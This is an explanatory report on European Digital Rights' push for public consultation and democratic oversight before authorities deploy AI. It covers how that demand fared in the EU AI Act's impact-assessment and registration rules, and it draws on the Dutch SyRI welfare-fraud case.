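# EDRi's Call for Public Consultation and Democratic Oversight Before Governments Deploy AI

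## What EDRi asked governments to do before using AI

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a Brussels-based network of organisations that campaign for rights online. Since June 2020 it has argued that public authorities should consult the public and the people affected, and submit to democratic scrutiny, before they use artificial intelligence (AI). EDRi made this demand to the European Union, which was then preparing its first general law on AI, and reworded it several times as the law developed.

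EDRi was responding to the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, set out its ideas for such a law in February 2020. EDRi summarised the plan in a guide for the public, *Public consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”*. The Commission wanted AI to be "trustworthy", and it wanted more investment in AI and more use of it in the public sector. It planned to impose mandatory requirements only on "high-risk" uses, identified partly by economic sector. EDRi objected that the Commission had assumed, without evidence, that AI should be promoted.

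The White Paper led to the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. The Act divides duties between providers, which develop AI systems and place them on the market, and deployers, which use them. A welfare office that uses an AI system is a deployer, for example. EU texts before the final Act called deployers "users". EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a paper from spring 2022, describes the Commission's original division. Providers of high-risk systems had to meet technical requirements, and in most cases they assessed their own compliance. Users had to follow the provider's instructions, ensure relevant data and monitor the system. The final Act keeps this basic division, and the EU is still putting it into effect. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, delays the duties for high-risk systems. *AI Omnibus*, a paper by the European Center for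 Not-for-Profit Law, calls this delay the amendment's most consequential change.

### The call of 4 June 2020

EDRi's *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* is the network's completed copy of the Commission's online questionnaire about the White Paper. One question asked respondents to rate six proposed actions from 1 ("not important at all") to 5, and EDRi gave "promoting the adoption of AI by the public sector" a 1. It opposed public-sector adoption unless there was evidence of substantial benefits and safeguards were strengthened, especially for human rights.

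EDRi made most of its proposals in free-text fields of 500 characters because the questionnaire had no boxes for them. It proposed criteria for when anyone may lawfully develop and deploy AI, and wanted developers and deployers, rather than the groups affected, to carry the burden of proof. It also called for standards for scientific and policy evidence and "mandatory democratic oversight before deployment of AI in public sphere".

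In the guide, EDRi put the same idea to ordinary respondents as three conditions for any government that uses AI in public functions such as healthcare, housing, education or welfare:

1. The government publishes clear reasons for using AI.
2. Scientific evidence shows that the technology works.
3. People have a say in whether the use is acceptable in a democratic society, particularly where the technology will play an important role in their access to vital services or their enjoyment of their rights.

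EDRi's third condition was that consultation cover whether to use the system at all, and not only how to configure one that an authority had already bought.

*Recommendations for a Fundamental Rights-based Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Chander, 2020), written by Sarah Chander, then EDRi's senior policy adviser, contains the fullest version of this call. It calls for "democratic oversight, control and consultation" over the development, design, testing and deployment of AI in the public sphere. This would involve national parliaments, oversight bodies, and citizens directly, possibly through "citizen boards". A later recommendation extends democratic oversight to procurement, the stage at which an authority chooses and buys a system. Oversight at this stage matters because a body that first hears of a system after the authority has signed the contract has little left to decide.

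Chander also wanted a human rights impact assessment for every AI application. This is a written study of how a system may harm people's rights, which later texts call a fundamental rights impact assessment. It would be public and cover effects on groups and institutions as well as individuals. Chander proposed a narrow definition of AI that would exclude "mundane and simplistic applications" from this requirement. In the questionnaire, EDRi added that reviewers should revisit the assessment during design, development, testing and deployment, and that failure to meet the standards could halt a deployment.

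These papers use three terms with different meanings. *Human oversight* means that a person supervises a system in operation, such as a caseworker who can overrule its output. The Commission included this in its list of possible requirements, and EDRi scored it 6 out of 6. *Democratic oversight* means that parliaments, oversight bodies or citizens scrutinise or control the deployment, and EDRi had to add this to the list itself. *Consultation* means asking people for their views before someone else makes a decision. A welfare office could have human oversight without democratic oversight if it trained its caseworkers to question risk scores but installed the system without any elected body having discussed it.

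In its summary of the package, *Can the EU make AI “trustworthy”?* (2020), EDRi asked for mandatory democratic oversight of procurement and deployment in the public sector and essential services. It also wanted authorities to be required to consult marginalised groups whom automated systems are likely to harm most. But it did not rate oversight and consultation equally. In footnote 17 to the recommendations, Chander presented citizen advisory boards as a more comprehensive way to involve the public than consultations or "dialogues" without decision-making power.

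In the same footnote, Chander acknowledged that methods for effective democratic oversight of public deployments need more research. Chander did not say who would sit on a citizen board, who would choose the members, or whether a vote against a system would stop it, though the word "control" suggests that it might. This is a large gap in a requirement that EDRi wanted to make mandatory across the EU, because legislators who fully agreed with it would still have had to design the institution themselves.

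It is also unclear exactly what the "public sphere" covers. Chander mostly meant public authorities, but the paper also mentions "de facto public domains, such as social media platforms" in its account of risks to democracy.

### Bans before consultation

Chander's recommendations began with legal limits on AI, followed by safeguards for uses within those limits. The uses to prohibit included indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public spaces (the mass capture of faces or other bodily features), predictive policing, autonomous lethal weapons and the general-purpose scoring of citizens. Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now, an EDRi member organisation, explained in EDRi's summary that the limits came first because no safeguard or remedy would make predictive policing or indiscriminate biometric surveillance acceptable. On that view, a mayor could not introduce face recognition in the main square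 even if most residents supported it in a consultation.

Under EDRi's proposals, the public would help decide where the limits lie. Chander wrote that further research and "democratic engagement" were necessary to determine the red lines, and in its guide EDRi suggested telling the Commission to consult the public and civil society on what counts as high-risk. That debate is about the law and happens once for everybody, while local consultations come later and concern only uses that the law permits.

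Both the bans and the call for public consultation cover welfare. Under Chander's list of bans, AI may not "solely determine" whether or how someone receives a vital service from the state, for example social security. The guide's third condition asks for a public say where AI plays "an important role" in access to vital services. Together, they make a workable rule in which the law forbids AI from deciding alone who gets benefits, and the public has a say before officials use AI to inform those decisions.

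EDRi did not word the ban consistently. In the questionnaire and the guide, the ban omits the word "solely" and covers "the use of AI to determine delivery of essential public services". Someone could read that as covering any system with a decisive influence, in which case the guide both prohibits a class of welfare systems and asks for a public say on much the same class. The version with "solely" is more coherent, and EDRi repeated it in its summary, but an authority can escape it by having officials sign off all decisions. How much the ban covers then depends on how carefully the officials review them, and Chander's paper itself warns of "automation bias", the tendency of people not to challenge an automated system's output.

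### How the demand changed between 2021 and 2023

EDRi, by then a network of 45 non-governmental organisations, responded to the Commission's proposal for the AI Act on 3 August 2021 in *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021). It complained that the proposal placed no specific duty on users to consult affected groups and provided no democratic oversight of AI in contexts vital to the public interest.

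EDRi drafted fairly precise requirements to address the lack of consultation. Before putting a high-risk system into use, the user would have to carry out an impact assessment. This would include consulting equality bodies, consumer protection agencies and data protection authorities, as well as civil society groups, the social partners (trade unions and employers' organisations), and the individuals and groups whom the use would affect. A separate clause repeated the duty to consult organisations that represent affected groups and required the user to document the results in the public assessment. The user would also have to set out how it would reduce each harm and how effective the measures were likely to be. If it could not outline adequate steps, "the system ought not to be deployed".

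EDRi proposed much less to remedy the lack of democratic oversight of individual deployments. The duties it proposed for users do not mention parliaments or citizen boards. Instead, EDRi wanted democratic control over the law itself, through a democratic process for adding new prohibitions and a "representative and democratically accountable" European AI Board, with seats for civil society and the social partners, that would update the lists of banned and high-risk uses.

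The duty to consult then disappeared from EDRi's demands for a few months. On 30 November 2021 EDRi and nine other organisations published a statement they had drafted together, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). It calls for an impact assessment before any high-risk deployment. The user would have to name the categories of people likely to be affected, assess the impact on them, and upload the results to the EU database, the public register that the Commission had proposed for high-risk systems, but would not have to speak to any of those people. This omission was probably a compromise among signatories, not a change of mind. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021), the web page that launched the statement, describes it as a "baseline agreement" and notes that some signatories held more extensive positions. The statement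 lists 114 organisations, and later papers give 123.

By 2022 EDRi was again calling for consultation, this time in draft legal text. It wrote amendments on the obligations of users with eight partners, and a working draft, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, sets out the procedure in detail. The user must first define the groups likely to be affected. During the assessment, it must notify the relevant authorities and "all relevant stakeholders" and give them six weeks to respond. If it finds a particular risk to a specific group, it must also notify established representatives of that group before the system goes into use. It must repeat the process for each new deployment. The draft keeps the bar on use without adequate mitigation and requires a user that decides to go ahead to publish the results.

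This draft limits what a consulted group could achieve in two ways. It requires the user to invite input, but not to respond to that input or explain why it was rejected. It also requires publication only after a decision to deploy, so an assessment that led a city to abandon a system could go unpublished, even though other cities might learn a good deal from it.

In May 2022 the coalition behind the joint statement reviewed the European Parliament's draft report on the proposal in *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022). It welcomed a duty on public authorities to register their high-risk systems, but criticised the absence of any impact assessment by users. It also asked that public authorities register all their uses of AI, whatever the level of risk.

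The two 2023 statements condense all this into a sentence or two. In April, ahead of the Parliament's vote, EDRi's *European Parliament* (2023), drafted jointly with 13 other organisations, called for users to be obliged to conduct and publish an assessment before each high-risk deployment and to "meaningfully engage civil society and affected people in this process". In July, as the Parliament, the member states' governments and the Commission began negotiating the final law, EDRi and 12 co-drafters repeated the demand in *EU Trilogues* (2023), specifying that it applied to "all public and private 'users' (deployers)". The list of signatories to that statement has 150 entries. Neither statement mentions six weeks or a bar on deployment, though both link to the 2022 amendments.

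Over three years, EDRi's demand narrowed in two ways. In 2020 EDRi wanted democratic oversight of AI throughout the public sphere, and it rejected the division into high and low risk as a loophole. From 2021 the duty to consult that it proposed applied only to high-risk systems. Chander had also wanted citizens to share in control, but affected people were now to contribute to the deployer's assessment and decision, the sort of exercise that footnote 17 had ranked below citizen boards. The most likely explanation is that the Commission had built its proposal on risk categories and on duties for individual companies and authorities, so an amendment that fitted this structure had better prospects than a new democratic institution. EDRi did not give that explanation in these papers.

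EDRi also widened the range of organisations its demand covered. In 2020, the democratic oversight it sought was mainly for public bodies. Private companies would have had to assess their systems, but Chander's paper did not require them to consult anyone. The August 2021 duty would have applied to every user of a high-risk system, including an employer that uses software to sort job applications. Some of the transparency rules EDRi wanted for public authorities still covered all AI systems, high-risk or not. Authorities would have had to notify everyone affected by a decision made with any such system, and the 2022 and 2023 statements still called for registering all systems in the public sphere.

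### A worked example: a city plans a benefit-fraud model

Suppose a city wants to buy a model that scores every housing benefit recipient for the likelihood of fraud. Investigators would then look into the households with the highest scores.

Under the 2020 version, the city first checks the project against the bans. If a high score automatically stops the payment, the model alone determines access to an essential service, and the city cannot go ahead. If an investigator examines each case and decides, the ban as Chander worded it does not cover the model, though EDRi's wording in the questionnaire might.

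Next, the city has to state the specific purpose, publish its reasons, and produce evidence that the model finds fraud and that the city needs it. The claimants do not have to prove that the model fails.

Democratic oversight should begin before the city signs a contract. Chander names national parliaments and oversight bodies. The paper does not mention city councils, but a council would be the natural equivalent for a municipal project. A citizen board might examine the tender, the design and the test results, and the city would have to consult the marginalised groups most likely to suffer from errors. The city would also publish a human rights impact assessment that covers collective effects, such as the model sending most investigators to one poor district.

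The 2021 version again begins with a ban, and the project may well fail sooner under this one. The Commission had proposed to prohibit some social scoring by public authorities, meaning rating people's trustworthiness based on their behaviour or characteristics. EDRi considered the wording too narrow, because practices like SyRI, a Dutch system that scored people for the risk of welfare fraud, would mostly fall outside the ban. It proposed replacing "trustworthiness" with "risk" and dropping the references to a single, general-purpose score. With those changes, a fraud model that combined benefit records with data from other parts of people's lives would probably be illegal, and the city would have nothing to consult about. A model that used only the benefit office's own files might still be legal.

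If it survives, the city checks whether the system is high-risk. The Commission's list includes systems that help decide on benefits. The city might argue that its model only selects files for inspection, and if that argument succeeded, the city would have no duty to consult. In the 2020 version, whether the system was high-risk would not matter, because oversight applied to the whole public sphere.

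If the model counts as high-risk, the city writes an impact assessment. It consults the equality body and the data protection authority, then claimants and the organisations that represent them, and records what they said. They might say that people with irregular incomes often file late corrections, which the model could mistake for fraud. The city must then set out a remedy, such as leaving late corrections out of the score, and estimate how well it will work. If it can't find an adequate remedy, it must not deploy the model. Otherwise, it publishes the assessment in the EU database. When it uses the model to make a decision about someone, it tells that person how and why it reached the decision.

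The two versions differ most clearly when the claimants' organisations reject the model outright but the city believes it has dealt with the harms. Under the 2020 version, their objection would go to bodies that were supposed to share control of the project, though EDRi never settled whether those bodies could veto it. Under the 2021 text, the city includes the objection in its published assessment and may still deploy the model.

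## The case for asking first, and the objections to it

EDRi never set out its reasons as a single argument. Put together from its papers of 2020 and 2022, they run roughly like this:

1. AI systems are often opaque and privately owned, and they give those who deploy them more power over those subject to them.
2. Much of the harm falls on groups, and its size depends on where and how someone uses the system.
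3. Technical checks by the provider and complaints by individuals therefore miss much of it.
4. The deployer should therefore have to justify the system before using it.
5. The deployer cannot do that properly without asking the people affected.

EDRi asserted the first three points and asked for the justification and the consultation, but this report partly reconstructs the links between the harms and those demands. In the questionnaire, EDRi put the burden of proof on developers and deployers without giving a reason. Chander argued for consultation because of the imbalance of power and how far AI can intrude on people's lives, but did not argue that the deployer would learn something it needed to know.

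Chander took the term "power asymmetry" from a 2019 Council of Europe study by the legal scholar Karen Yeung. The imbalance begins with information, because authorities and companies disclose little about the systems they use in public services. People may not know that a system played a part in a decision about them, let alone object to it. Chander also warned that public services would become "not only automated, but privately owned". *Introduce obligations on users of high-risk AI systems*, the spring 2022 amendments paper by EDRi and eight partners, applied this worry to the draft AI Act. The groups argued that if the law relied on providers to find and fix the risks, large technology firms would set the terms of public services, whether or not those firms had the expertise or any interest in protecting rights.

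Policing is the clearest example of the point about groups. If a predictive tool sends more patrols to a district, it affects all the residents, but they have no decision to appeal against, unlike someone whose benefits are stopped. In its guide for the public, EDRi wrote that data protection and anti-discrimination law often provide no remedy for such harms because these laws focus on the individual.

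EDRi uses the example of a face authentication system, which verifies that people are who they claim to be, to show what a provider's checks can miss. The system could meet every technical requirement in the Act and still violate rights once a particular shopping centre installed it, for instance through disproportionate surveillance that makes people afraid to use the place freely. The provider can measure how often the system confuses two faces, but it does not know who shops there or whether they have anywhere else to go. Better accuracy would not necessarily help, because it can also make surveillance more effective. Computer Weekly's *EU Act ‘must empower those affected by AI systems to take action’* reports that EDRi made a broader complaint in September 2021, arguing that policymakers who treat AI's harms as a matter of data quality hand power over social questions to technology companies.

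The example shows that someone has to examine the place of use, but the shopping centre could hire a good lawyer to do that without asking the shoppers. There are two possible reasons to ask them anyway. They may know things that the lawyer does not, or they may be entitled to a say whatever they know. The reason for asking affects what kind of consultation is enough. A few weeks of written comments may be enough to collect information, but to correct an imbalance of power, the people consulted need some means of changing the decision.

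The case for public consultation and oversight before governments deploy AI rests on how hard it is to repair the damage later, even if a complaint succeeds. *Regulating AI without the people* (Alrawi, 2025) describes Franciska Manuputty, a single mother whom the Dutch tax authorities falsely accused of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithmic system. The authorities ordered her to repay €30,000, and she ended up relying on food banks and facing eviction.

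### Duplication and cost

Opponents of a mandatory fundamental rights impact assessment argued that it would duplicate existing law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a data protection impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people's "rights and freedoms" at high risk. Its Article 35(9) provides for seeking the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". The draft AI Act would also require providers to manage risks and report serious incidents.

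Lawrence-Archer (2023) answered this argument in detail in *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, a legal opinion on the draft AI Act. Lawrence-Archer wrote the opinion for a client and reported the opponents' case as the client had described it, without naming any opponents.

The opinion identifies several gaps in the GDPR's assessment. The assessment applies only to personal data, so a police force that allocated patrols using anonymised crime statistics would not need one, even if the system repeatedly sent officers to the same minority neighbourhoods. Guidance from the French and Irish data protection authorities concentrates on leaks and misuse of data, with little about discrimination. And if a deployer cannot reduce the risks, the data protection authority has to step in, whereas the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act required the deployer not to use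 the system.

Lawrence-Archer argued that the GDPR does not define "where appropriate" in its consultation requirement, "stripping the requirement of any practically enforceable meaning". That criticism is fair, but the Parliament's draft was hedged too, since deployers had to involve representatives of affected people only "to best extent possible". Its firmer parts were a duty to notify the relevant bodies and a six-week period for them to respond.

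Lawrence-Archer conceded that the opinion could not prove that existing assessments neglect fundamental rights, because organisations rarely publish those assessments. The opinion also gives the example of software that only schedules job interviews, which would count as high-risk under the AI Act but would probably not need a GDPR assessment. Lawrence-Archer presented this as a gap in the GDPR, but an employer could reasonably argue that such software leaves little to consult about.

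The Dutch government made a related argument in court about SyRI, a system that linked records from municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies, and flagged people and companies for fraud investigations. The State argued that it had assessed the privacy effects of the SyRI law as a whole and did not need to repeat the assessment for each project. The Hague District Court rejected that defence in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). The assessment was older than the GDPR, and the State had not explained why it could not assess each project when the court knew of only five.

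Duplication is therefore a good reason to combine the two assessments, as the Parliament's draft did, but not to drop either one.

The objection about time also applies to democratic deliberation more generally. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) favours combining expertise with public participation, but first sets out the case for leaving decisions to experts, including the argument that the pace of AI "creates temporal pressures that conflict with democratic deliberation". The time needed depends on the method. France's citizens' convention on climate, which began in 2019, paid 150 people to take part in seven sessions over several months. The Parliament's draft set a period of six weeks and exempted small and medium-sized companies from consulting at all. The Dutch ministry began its project on the SyRI law in 2011 and the law took effect in January 2014, so six weeks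 would have added little to the process.

Delay also does harm if a system works. Sabir, who led that project, gave the officials' view under oath to an inquiry by the lower house of the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2023). She said that municipalities had many claimants to check and few staff, and that linking records let them concentrate on the cases that most needed a closer look. The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem. The State put social security fraud alone at €153 million, and the claimants in the case did not dispute the figure.

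It is uncertain whether SyRI did much about fraud. In 2012 an inspectorate reported that record linking had uncovered some fraud, but that municipalities gave too little feedback for it to judge the real effect. Sabir testified that her department did no further research into effectiveness, though it did make giving feedback a legal duty. At the time of the judgment, DutchNews.nl (2020) cited a report in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that it was unclear whether SyRI had detected any fraud in four of the areas where officials had used it. Because the ministry had not established that SyRI worked, any objection it made to a six-week delay would be weak.

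### Secrecy

The State refused to disclose SyRI's risk model and indicators, even to the judges, for a serious reason, which was that people could then adjust their behaviour. One indicator mentioned during the law's preparation was a person having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles within a short time. Someone who knew this could put a garage in a relative's name to avoid matching the indicator. The same worry arises in policing and migration, where the final AI Act makes exceptions to its transparency rules.

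But secrecy also prevented anyone from checking the State's account. The State described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but The Hague District Court could not tell whether this was correct or whether the model was biased against poor people or immigrants. The court took the risk of bias seriously because SyRI could process so much data and used risk profiles. Officials had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which the court said was not necessarily disproportionate in itself. People flagged by the system did not automatically learn of it, and the court found it hard to see how they could defend themselves.

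The judges objected to the lack of insight into the model "without further legal safeguards to compensate", and they noted that no independent body reviewed a project before it began. They did not say that a government must publish everything, which leaves room for a compromise. An independent board could examine the indicators in confidence, while claimants discussed a project's purpose, the kinds of data it used and the choice of neighbourhood. Some openness was possible, because the State told the court that the model gave points for each indicator, more for unlikely ones, and flagged cases above a threshold. Municipalities also had a template letter for telling residents about a project in advance, and used it in at least one Rotterdam project.

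EDRi's demand that deployers publish their assessments is harder to reconcile with secrecy than its demand for consultation is. A fraud office can consult claimants without disclosing its scoring rules, but publishing a full account of how its model might fail could reveal much about the criteria the model uses.

### Elected bodies already decide

Defenders of representative government ask why a system needs further approval once parliament has authorised it. The Dutch minister Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius made this argument in the 2022–2023 parliamentary year, when the party D66 wanted to debate a later data-sharing law known as the WGS. According to the record of the Tweede Kamer, she was astonished by the request. The lower house had passed the law by a large majority in 2020, and it was now the Senate's turn to consider it. Her objection was about procedure, but it relies on a broader principle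 that a decision by elected representatives stands until other elected representatives reopen it. Courts follow a version of this principle too. The Hague judges said they had to show restraint in reviewing the SyRI law because making laws is the legislature's job.

SyRI is a good test because it had a proper basis in statute. The lower house passed the bill on 12 September 2013 without debate or a vote, as the Tweede Kamer's *Hamerstukken* (2013) records. It dealt with the bill alongside another on the supervision of financial conglomerates. Passing laws without debate was not unusual. The Dutch Pirate Party (Piratenpartij) cites a count by the investigative platform Investico, which found that the house passed 32% of laws this way between 2007 and 2010, and about 38% in more recent years.

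The vote also settled little about how officials would use SyRI. A government decree, not the Act, listed the 17 categories of data that SyRI could process. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, warned in 2014 that it was difficult to think of personal data that the list left out, but the lower house had passed the Act months earlier. The minister then approved individual projects at the request of the bodies involved, on the advice of a steering group drawn largely from organisations that fight fraud. The law did not require an elected body to decide whether to use SyRI on a particular neighbourhood in Rotterdam or Haarlem.

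The law was also prepared in a rather closed way. Sabir testified that the need for legislation was "settled from the start". When the committee asked her whether anyone outside the steering group had been involved in the project, she could think of no one. She had earlier mentioned, however, talks with the data protection authority and requests from municipalities that wanted more powers to link data.

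Some Dutch critics think the problem goes beyond SyRI. Reijer Passchier, a constitutional lawyer quoted in Leiden University's *Reijer Passchier’s AI research cited in Follow The Money article* (2021), argues that parliament and the courts often don't understand how government systems work, so they can't monitor the executive properly. The inquiry that heard Sabir later told the Tweede Kamer that all three branches of the state had been "blind" to people and the law in Dutch fraud policy generally.

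SyRI does not prove that consulting claimants would have worked better. The Council of State saw the danger without consulting anyone in a problem district, and the government went ahead anyway. Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued, says the government adopted its advisers' criticism only "cosmetically". A ministry that disregards the Council of State could also disregard a claimants' group. Representative bodies can also scrutinise legislation more closely than they did in 2013. After the lower house passed the WGS, the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, asked the Council of State for further advice before debating the bill.

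The court struck down the SyRI provisions because they violated the right to private life, mainly because they lacked transparency and independent checks. It did not rule on consultation. The State did not appeal. The case does show that a system can have a legal basis without elected politicians having examined it. Chander's proposal to involve national parliaments in oversight would have addressed this directly.

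The other part of the objection is that organised groups may not speak for the people affected, and the SyRI case gives this some support. The claimants included the Landelijke Cliëntenraad, a statutory council of organisations that represent users of benefit and employment services. The court ruled the council's claim inadmissible because it had no legal personality, and also ruled out two writers who could not show that SyRI had processed their data. The remaining claimants were a committee of human rights lawyers, two civil rights and privacy organisations and an association of psychotherapy practices, supported by a trade union. People claiming benefits had not elected these groups to act for them.

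These unelected groups won a judgment that protects claimants, so such groups can be useful. But a lawsuit only has to establish whether a law is valid, while a consultation also has to find out what claimants would accept. A privacy organisation may care much more about data sharing than someone who mostly wants the benefit office to pay on time. A duty to consult would work better if it required the deployer to approach bodies such as the client council and to speak to some claimants directly. EDRi's drafts mentioned both organisations and individuals but did not say what to do when the two disagree.

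### Consultation without power

Critics of participation, by contrast, think that consulting people without giving them any power mainly helps the authority, which can then present a decision it has already taken as one the public helped to make.

The classic statement is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) by Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in American federal programmes. Arnstein ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power they give citizens. She put manipulation and "therapy" at the bottom and did not count them as participation. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because citizens can speak but cannot make sure anyone acts on what they say. In her view, only partnership, delegated power and citizen control give them real influence. Mona Sloane and colleagues applied a similar criticism to AI in *Participation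 Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warned of "participation-washing", in which developers use people's time and knowledge to improve a system, or its reputation, without sharing control over it.

The six-week consultation in EDRi's 2022 amendments is tokenism by Arnstein's standard. Chander came close to saying so in 2020, writing in a footnote that citizen advisory boards were preferable. But these boards may not be much better, because Arnstein classed them as "placation" if officials pick the members and can ignore or outvote them. Chander didn't say whether officials could do either, so the proposal can't be placed on Arnstein's ladder of participation.

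France's climate convention shows that even an ambitious exercise can end this way. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit its proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to direct implementation. Its members produced 149 proposals. Ter-Minassian reports that most did not take effect in their original form, and that the climate law of 2021 weakened several important ones. The convention did influence the law, but its members had no way to enforce the promise.

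EDRi's best answer is that a consultation can have consequences even if nobody gets a veto. In the 2022 paper, EDRi argued that published assessments and a public register would let affected people and public interest organisations "oversee, and if necessary, challenge" a system. Suppose the city in the benefit-fraud example publishes the claimants' warning about irregular incomes and deploys the model unchanged. If the claimants turn out to be right, a court or a newspaper can use the published warning to show that the city knew of the risk, whereas the groups that sued over SyRI had no such record.

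This answer depends on the city publishing what people told it and how it responded. If it reports only that it consulted stakeholders, the critics are right, and the consultation may make the system harder to challenge. The bar on deployment in the Parliament's draft would not have solved this by itself, because the deployer would have judged whether its own plan for reducing the harm was good enough.

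### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether consultation changes decisions. To show that it does, EDRi needs cases in which an authority altered or dropped a system because of what affected people told it. A case in which officials had already lost confidence in the system would be weaker evidence. Another question is who may speak for the people affected. Parliament has a mandate but may never examine the individual project, and the campaign groups that do examine it closely have no mandate from claimants.

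The dispute over secrecy is about how much fraudsters could gain from knowing the indicators. The Dutch State asserted that they would benefit, but the court had no means of testing this. Whether the burden of consultation is proportionate depends on how many systems the duty covers. Six weeks of consultation is reasonable for a model used to send investigators into people's homes, but excessive for software that books interview rooms.

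## What the EU AI Act kept of the proposal

The final AI Act requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's rights before using it, as EDRi had asked since 2020. It does not require them to consult anyone when doing so. The European Parliament voted for a duty to consult in June 2023, but negotiators removed it near the end of the talks on the final text.

### How the duty to consult became optional

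The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not require users to assess effects on rights or to consult anybody, and the member states' governments added neither duty to the position they agreed in December 2022. The Parliament introduced the duty to assess, as Alessandro Mantelero, a legal scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, recounts in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). He thought the Commission's proposal fell short on fundamental rights.

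The Parliament's version, Article 29a, covered public and private deployers of nearly all high-risk systems. Its six-week consultation was close to the one EDRi and its partners had drafted in 2022, except that it exempted smaller companies and qualified the duty to involve representatives of affected people.

Article 29a was also weak because most of its examples of representatives were official bodies. It listed equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, the social partners and data protection agencies, so a welfare office could perhaps have complied by writing to two agencies without hearing from any claimants.

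The final Article 27 has no paragraph on consultation. The remaining text on it is in recital 96, part of the introduction that explains the law's purpose. *Article 27*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the provision, shows that under this recital deployers, particularly in the public sector, "could involve" stakeholders, including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. Courts may use a recital to interpret an article, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles leave out, so a city can ignore this one without breaking any rule.

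The Parliament also wanted employers to consult workers' representatives, and try to reach an agreement with them, before using a high-risk system at work. The final Act only requires employers to inform the representatives and the workers concerned.

The three institutions negotiated in private, and the published drafts do not show who wanted the duty to consult removed, or why.

### What Article 27 requires

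Article 27 applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to banks and insurers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. It leaves out most private deployers, as well as systems that help run critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. A city that uses a high-risk AI system to sort applications for its own vacancies must therefore assess the effect on applicants' rights, but a company that does the same does not have to. EDRi had wanted the duty to cover both.

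The assessment has six parts, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #6* (2024) explains for companies. The deployer must describe:

1. the processes in which it will use the system;
2. how long and how often it intends to use it;
3. the categories of people and groups whom the use is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
5. how staff will supervise the system;
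6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

The Parliament's version would have required deployers to check that their use of a system complied with fundamental rights law and to write a detailed plan for reducing the harms. It would also have barred them from deploying the system without such a plan. Article 27 of the final Act drops all three provisions. The sixth item in the assessment it requires covers what deployers will do if the risks materialise.

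The deployer must finish the assessment before it first uses the system, and update it when any of the six parts changes. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, or on an existing one by the provider. This somewhat weakens the reason for assigning the assessment to the deployer, which was that a system's effects depend on where it is used. How much it does so depends largely on how strictly the authorities interpret "similar".

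After finishing the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27, the deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It uses a template that the Commission's AI Office must supply. The Act allows exemptions from sending the results for exceptional reasons such as public security. The deployer does not need the authority's approval, and Article 27 sets no waiting period.

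The procedure is short for the city with the benefit-fraud model. If the model counts as a system for deciding on benefits, the provider cannot argue that it is too minor to be high-risk, because the Act treats any system in the listed areas as high-risk if it profiles people. The city lists housing benefit claimants as an affected group, describes the risk of false accusations, names the official who will check the scores, and sets up a complaints desk. If nobody at the benefit office knows that people with irregular incomes often file late corrections, the assessment will not mention it, but the city will still have complied.

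### What people can look up

Article 71 of the Act puts the Commission in charge of the EU database, and Article 49 sets out who must register. The provider first registers a high-risk system, describing its purpose, the information it uses and its operating logic. Before using the system, a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, must register that use and include summaries of the fundamental rights impact assessment and any data protection impact assessment. If the provider has not registered the system, the authority may not use it.

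Only these summaries become public. Private deployers do not have to register, so a bank sends its assessment to the market surveillance authority and publishes nothing. Public authorities do not have to register AI systems that are not high-risk, although EDRi and its partners had asked for a register of every use in the public sector.

Police, migration, asylum and border authorities register in a closed section of the database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Under the 2024 text, they enter less information than other deployers. They give contact details and a link to the provider's entry, but not a summary of their assessment. Residents therefore cannot use the database to find out whether their local police use a high-risk system.

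The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, whether a public authority or a private company operates them. It does not require governments to assess or register these systems. If the police also use such a system against ordinary crime, the Act applies, but enforcing it depends on someone noticing that second use.

The Act comes closest to democratic oversight before deployment in its rules on live facial recognition. Police may use it in public spaces only for certain purposes, and only in a country that has passed a law allowing it. A national parliament therefore has to decide before the police can begin, which is roughly what Chander proposed in 2020 for AI in the public sphere generally. Police must also complete an impact assessment, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. But EDRi and its partners wanted a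 ban, and objected that these rules would make some uses legal in the EU for the first time.

### The coalition's verdict

EDRi and its partners assessed the law on 3 April 2024, shortly before its adoption, in a joint analysis that Amnesty International published as *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). They said they had persuaded lawmakers to make deployers register, when the original proposal covered only providers, and had convinced the EU institutions of the need for impact assessments.

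The coalition plausibly influenced Article 29a, since its 2022 amendments contained the article's main elements a year before the Parliament voted for it. The registration requirement is harder to credit to the coalition alone, because the governments' position of December 2022 already required many public authorities to register.

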